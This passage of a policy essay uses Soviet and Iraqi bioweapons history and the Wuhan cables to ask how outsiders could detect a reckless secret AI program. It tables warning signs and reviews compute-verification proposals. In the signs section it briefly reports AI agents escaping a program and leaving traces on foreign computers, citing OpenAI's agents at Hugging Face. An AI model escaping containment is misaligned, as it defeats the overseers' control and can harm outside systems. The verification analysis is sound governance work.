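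American agencies suspected part of this in the 1980s. They had identified at least seven military sites and inferred from scientific publications that Soviet researchers were trying to engineer germs. But the CIA's head of arms control said these estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility". Many officials also assumed that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with germs. *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes this mistake as believing that only "the size of the bang" matters.

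In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain and described the program. This gave the British and American governments an inside account 16 years after Biopreparat was founded, but they kept it quiet. The Spectator (1993) named Pasechnik more than three years later and wrote that no British publication had done so before. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992. One American scientist who debriefed him dismissed part of his account as "sheer fantasy".

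Most employees could not have given such an account. Managers told outsiders and junior staff that the institutes did civilian work, and told a smaller group that they were developing defenses against germ weapons. Only a few people officially knew about the offensive program. At the Vector virus institute, this was 30 people out of 4,200, or less than 1%, according to slides from the University of Maryland (2019). Many of the others guessed that the program existed.

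Soviet officials also deceived each other. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published internal papers, including a selective account of the program that a senior official sent to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. An agency that intercepted every word spoken in a leader's office might therefore have recorded a false statement that the speaker believed.

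The defectors also gave details about safety that satellites could not show. Alibek described how a Vector scientist, Nikolai Ustinov, pricked himself in 1988 while injecting guinea pigs with Marburg virus. He was wearing thin gloves instead of the usual thick mitts, and the institute had no antiserum. After he died, colleagues took a more powerful strain of the virus from his organs, and the military approved it as a weapon.

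A careful secret program may be easier to detect than a careless one. The Soviet program took some precautions, including airlocks, air filters and separate air supplies for workers, and these helped expose it. British and American experts who visited its sites in the early 1990s noticed that the containment was too elaborate for the work their hosts described. Iraq made germ weapons in buildings with no physical containment, so it had less of this kind of evidence to hide.

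### Iraq, where concealment looked like a program

Western agencies underestimated Iraq's biological weapons and later overestimated them. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they failed to identify Al Hakam, a factory built to produce anthrax and other agents. After the war, Iraq lied to United Nations inspectors until 1995, when the evidence the inspectors had collected forced it to admit that it had produced such agents.

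In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile facilities for making them, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*. The claim about mobile facilities relied on a single defector, known as Curveball. After the 2003 invasion, a large search found that Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons and had not restarted its programs, Arms Control Today reported. Laurence Silberman, who co-chaired the official inquiry, told PBS that the agencies had relied on assumptions without good evidence for them.

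Analysts' main assumption was that Iraq was still hiding weapons because it had hidden them before. A CIA review, which beSpacific's *National Security Archive FOIA Request Surfaces WMD Document* dates to January 2006, criticized them for not considering how events looked to the Iraqis. The agency conceded, in a passage quoted by PJ Media (2012), that most of what Iraq said was accurate by the end of 1995.

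Analysts who expected Iraq to deceive them could mistake its cooperation for deception. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that an intercepted order to "remove" references to nerve agents from military instructions was evidence of concealment. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* reports that a later military study found Iraq had instead been trying to comply by clearing away traces of its old programs.

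A search can be a fair test only if finding nothing lowers suspicion. Suppose analysts think there is an 80% chance that a country has a secret program, and inspectors would have a 60% chance of finding it. If the inspectors find nothing, the analysts' estimate should fall to about 62%, which is still high enough to justify more inspections. But analysts who explain every empty building as good concealment will stay at 80% no matter how many buildings the inspectors search.

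### The Wuhan cables

American diplomats once got a rare look at safety staffing at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese government institute that had recently opened a laboratory for the most dangerous germs. The laboratory's existence was no secret, but outsiders knew little about how it worked. *China Opens First Bio Safety Level 4 Laboratory*, a cable from the U.S. Embassy in Beijing dated January 19, 2018, praised the facility as state-of-the-art but reported a shortage of the highly trained people needed to run it safely.

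The source was unusually good because the institute's own scientists had mentioned the shortage. The Washington Post column *State Department cables warned of safety issues at Wuhan lab studying bat coronaviruses* (2020) says that the embassy's science officials drafted the cable and that it warned of a pandemic risk from the institute's research on bat coronaviruses. The cable's text, which the State Department released in July 2020 after the newspaper sued for it, presents the threat from bat viruses as a reason to continue studying them. CNN (2020) adds that the diplomats thought ties with a Texas university, which was reportedly training technicians, could help relieve the shortage.

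The cable is not enough to determine whether the COVID-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident. The diplomats wrote it almost two years before the first known cases, and the institute could have trained more staff or lost some in that time. They said the shortage limited the laboratory's productivity, so managers may have responded cautiously by doing less work. The institute also did much of its coronavirus research in other laboratories with lower containment levels. New facilities of this kind often lack experienced staff without causing an outbreak.

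American intelligence agencies have since disagreed about the origin of the virus, and several have little confidence in their own conclusions. The cable was still useful evidence in 2018, when someone could have acted on it by sending more trainers. It was much less useful later, when people tried to use it to explain a particular event.

### The six signs in a secret AI program

The six signs would leave some traces even in a secret AI program, but most would be faint and could have an innocent explanation. The table is a judgment based partly on these historical cases, because no secret AI program has been exposed and studied as they were.

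| Sign | Possible trace | Who could collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety culture | Accounts of how managers treated an accident or a warning | Officials who debrief defectors; agencies that intercept messages | A witness may know only one part of the program, or invent things |
| Security practices | Guards, isolated networks, limits on staff travel | Satellite analysts; spies; foreign hackers | Shows fear of theft, not control over the AI |
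| Governance structure | Decrees, budgets, the ministry in charge | Spies; analysts who read official documents | The people with formal authority may not know what is happening |
| Leadership statements | Speeches, private assurances, intercepted calls | Diplomats; agencies that intercept messages | A leader may lie, or may repeat a subordinate's lie |
| Safety-staff departures | Researchers who defect or stop appearing at conferences | Colleagues abroad; immigration officials | The state may have recruited them for safety work, or banned them from traveling |
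| Disregard of published commitments | Purchases or activity that conflict with a treaty | Inspectors; export-control officials | Shows a forbidden activity, which its managers may run carefully or carelessly |

Safety-staff departures are the warning sign that would change the most. A worried researcher at an American company can resign and write an essay. Soviet weapons scientists who objected to their work felt they could not quit without extreme consequences, so no one could tell what they thought from the absence of resignations. AI researchers can move more freely than people in a closed Soviet city could, but governments can restrict them too. In 2025 the news site *The Information* reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had made some employees hand over their passports.

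Defectors are the best source on safety culture, but they are rare and come forward late, and Curveball showed how much damage one bad source can do. As with company insiders, the best protection is details that can be checked, such as the date of an accident and the name of the person who reported it. Interviewers also need to understand the work. According to Smithson, American intelligence officials did not debrief Sergei Popov, a leading Soviet weapons scientist, until eight years after he arrived, and then hardly asked about his past work.

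Purchases are better evidence that a program exists. In 1988 Iraq bought about 40 tons of material for growing bacteria in the name of its health ministry, far more than its hospitals could use. Purchases of advanced AI chips are similarly revealing, because few companies can make them and a large project needs thousands. But a chip order shows only the planned scale of a project, not whether anyone will test the model.

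Satellites can find a large data center by its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. A government that wanted to carry out 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in California's law, would need about 58 days with 50,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. If each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would draw 70 megawatts, as much as a small city. With 5,000 chips, it would draw 7 megawatts, which is much easier to hide, but the job would take 19 months.

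Outsiders who can see a data center may not be able to tell whether it is doing ordinary work. The outsides of the buildings at Stepnogorsk gave little hint of the huge factory inside. In 1991 the American-led coalition bombed an Iraqi infant formula plant that had no part in the weapons program and missed Al Hakam entirely. A government could hide an AI project even better by placing it in a commercial data center, much as Biopreparat hid weapons work in institutes that also made medicines.

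Missing publications can also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission and correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb. Popov drew a similar conclusion when his former colleagues published only a few "lousy, lousy papers". This sign is weaker for AI, because leading companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons.

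Intercepted messages could show how managers discuss a failed test or an escaped AI agent, which would be excellent evidence of recklessness. But the listener needs to know the context, because an order to delete a dangerous model's records could be a cover-up or a precaution against theft.

Other countries could also learn of an AI accident without spying. In 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident. AI agents that escaped from a secret program might leave traces on foreign computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. But the victims could easily mistake the accident for a deliberate attack, and the government running the program might rather be falsely accused of hacking than admit it had lost control.

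### What verification would reveal

Researchers have proposed ways for countries to check whether others are keeping an agreement on AI. Most of the proposals focus on chips, because counting chips is easier than judging what a country intends.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit describes a system for checking large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it was training, and the developer would keep records of the whole run. Inspectors would compare the fingerprints from a sample of chips with these records, and repeat small parts of the training to check that the records were genuine. Because inspectors can only sample chips they know about, countries would also need to track where the chips were.

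*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) compares ten methods for detecting unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers. Some, such as satellite images, energy monitoring and customs records, need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. Others depend on inspections or on special features in the chips. A country could pass all of these checks on computing power and still ignore alarming test results.

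Mauricio Baker and colleagues address safety more directly in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). One rule they consider would let countries widely deploy a powerful model only after evaluating its risks and judging them manageable. They describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance, which use features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and people, for example through whistleblower programs. They caution that many of the technologies have not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

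The table gives a rough assessment of what such methods could show.

| Method | Computing power | Safety practice |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and energy records | Large data centers | Almost nothing |
| Customs records and chip tracking | The number and location of chips | Almost nothing |
| Secure records from chips | The size of a training run | Whether an agreed test took place, but not whether anyone acted on it |
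| Inspections and staff interviews | Whether the declared equipment is real | Who can stop a project and how staff handle incidents, unless they have rehearsed their answers |
| Whistleblower channels | Undeclared sites | Suppressed warnings, if staff dare to report them |

An agreement to limit computing power can still reduce danger because it restrains careful and careless programs alike, but it doesn't help a government tell which kind it is facing. To do that, the agreement would also need rules about conduct, such as a duty to report escapes or to let outsiders question safety staff, and inspectors with the right to check compliance.

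Inspections revealed more about biological weapons programs than most governments expected. Inspectors in Iraq found what satellites had missed, and analysts read aerial photographs more accurately after inspectors explained what the buildings contained. Soviet staff hid equipment and memorized cover stories before visits in the early 1990s, but the visitors still became more suspicious.

Getting access was harder. Russia ended those visits by demanding long negotiations about the rules and access to American laboratories overseas. The treaty on biological weapons still has no inspection system, partly because the United States rejected a draft in 2001. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty, because a country that wants to question another's safety researchers would have to let foreigners question its own, putting valuable secrets at risk on both sides.

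### Chinese developers and American secrecy

Some developers fall between an open company and a secret state program because they are publicly known but disclose little. Three leading Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had published no safety framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Of the three, only Z.ai answered the institute's survey. The institute's reviewers attributed much of Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership. One reviewer called leaving the most extreme risks entirely to the government "complete passivity".

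This silence also occurs outside China, so it should not be treated as a distinctively Chinese sign of recklessness. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed international commitments in Seoul in 2024 and promised to publish a framework by February 2025. Mistral, in France, made the same promise, and the institute found no published framework from either company. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign, so they have broken no such promise. Counting only broken commitments would make Z.ai look worse than Alibaba or DeepSeek, although the institute found Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers.

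Chinese companies also give regulators information that foreigners do not see. Before releasing a chatbot to the Chinese public, a developer generally has to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. The assessment mostly covers forbidden content, so regulators probably learn little from it about whether a model could escape from a test environment. But the companies may have told their regulator more than they have published. DeepSeek was willing to disclose more about safety when someone with influence asked. It added safety information to its paper on the R1 model in response to reviewers for the journal *Nature*, which published the paper in September 2025.

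The institute also notes American allegations that leading Chinese firms have military ties, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny. If such ties exist, outsiders might be seeing only a company's commercial work while its other work stays secret. A lack of published evidence cannot confirm or rule that out.

Some of the US government's work with AI developers is also hidden from outsiders. Anthropic tests its models for nuclear and radiological risks with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, and doesn't publish the results. There is good reason for this, since a detailed report could help someone build a weapon, but the public has to trust two organizations that both want the arrangement to continue. In June 2025 Anthropic also announced models for national security agencies. These models refuse less often when handling classified material.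 Anthropic said they had passed the same safety testing as its other models, but outsiders cannot check this.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, within days of its release, citing national security. Outsiders could see that officials were worried, but such an order is weak evidence that a developer was careless unless outsiders can see what the officials found. The case does show that an American developer can face serious government concerns that outsiders would not learn about from its published documents.

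Sometimes even the developer cannot see how a government uses its system. The institute reports that Dario Amodei, asked about Anthropic's possible role in a strike in Iran that reportedly killed about 120 children, said he did not know how the military had used the company's system. An observer can learn little about a model from a company's safety framework once the model is being used by an agency that reports to nobody outside the government. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

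### What silence says about recklessness

Silence is evidence of recklessness only if careful developers would be less likely than reckless ones to stay silent. That depends on what a developer would gain or lose by speaking. In the invented figures below, an observer initially thinks each developer has a 20% chance of being reckless.

| Developer | Silent if reckless | Silent if careful | Likelihood ratio | Chance of recklessness after silence |
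|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company whose customers and rivals expect disclosure | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| Company that few people ask for disclosure | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Secret state program | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |

A secret state program's silence is not evidence that it is reckless or that it is careful, because either kind of program would be silent.

A better argument for suspicion is that secrecy might make a program more careless. Its managers have no journalists, insurers or independent auditors to worry about, and staff who notice a danger have few people to tell. An observer who finds this convincing should start with an estimate above 20% for every secret program, but still could not tell which ones were worse. Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk support the argument only weakly, because historians study secret programs that had disasters more than those that did not.

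The problem occurs in democracies too. In December 1949 the American plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, deliberately released radioactive iodine over the surrounding area, partly to test ways of detecting Soviet plants. The public found out in 1986, a little over 36 years later. That delay was more than four years longer than the one for Kyshtym.

A government that assumes the worst about a silent rival can also help create the danger it fears. In the late 1960s the United States fed the Soviet Union false information suggesting a secret American germ weapons program. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports two historians' view that this may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. The evidence for an effect is thin, since none of the available Politburo papers mention the operation,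 according to the University of Maryland slides. But a government that believes a rival is secretly racing toward advanced AI has an obvious reason to race too, and to spend less time on safety.

Governments can learn more from how a rival answers a specific request than from its silence. They could ask the rival to explain a suspicious incident, share a test method that reveals nothing about its models, or let one safety researcher speak to foreign colleagues. A careful program could often agree without giving up much, so a refusal would be modest evidence of a problem, though a careful program might also refuse for fear of spies. The government asking must also be willing to believe a good answer. Iraq let inspectors back in before the 2003 invasion, and they reported no evidence of weapons stockpiles, but the invasion went ahead.
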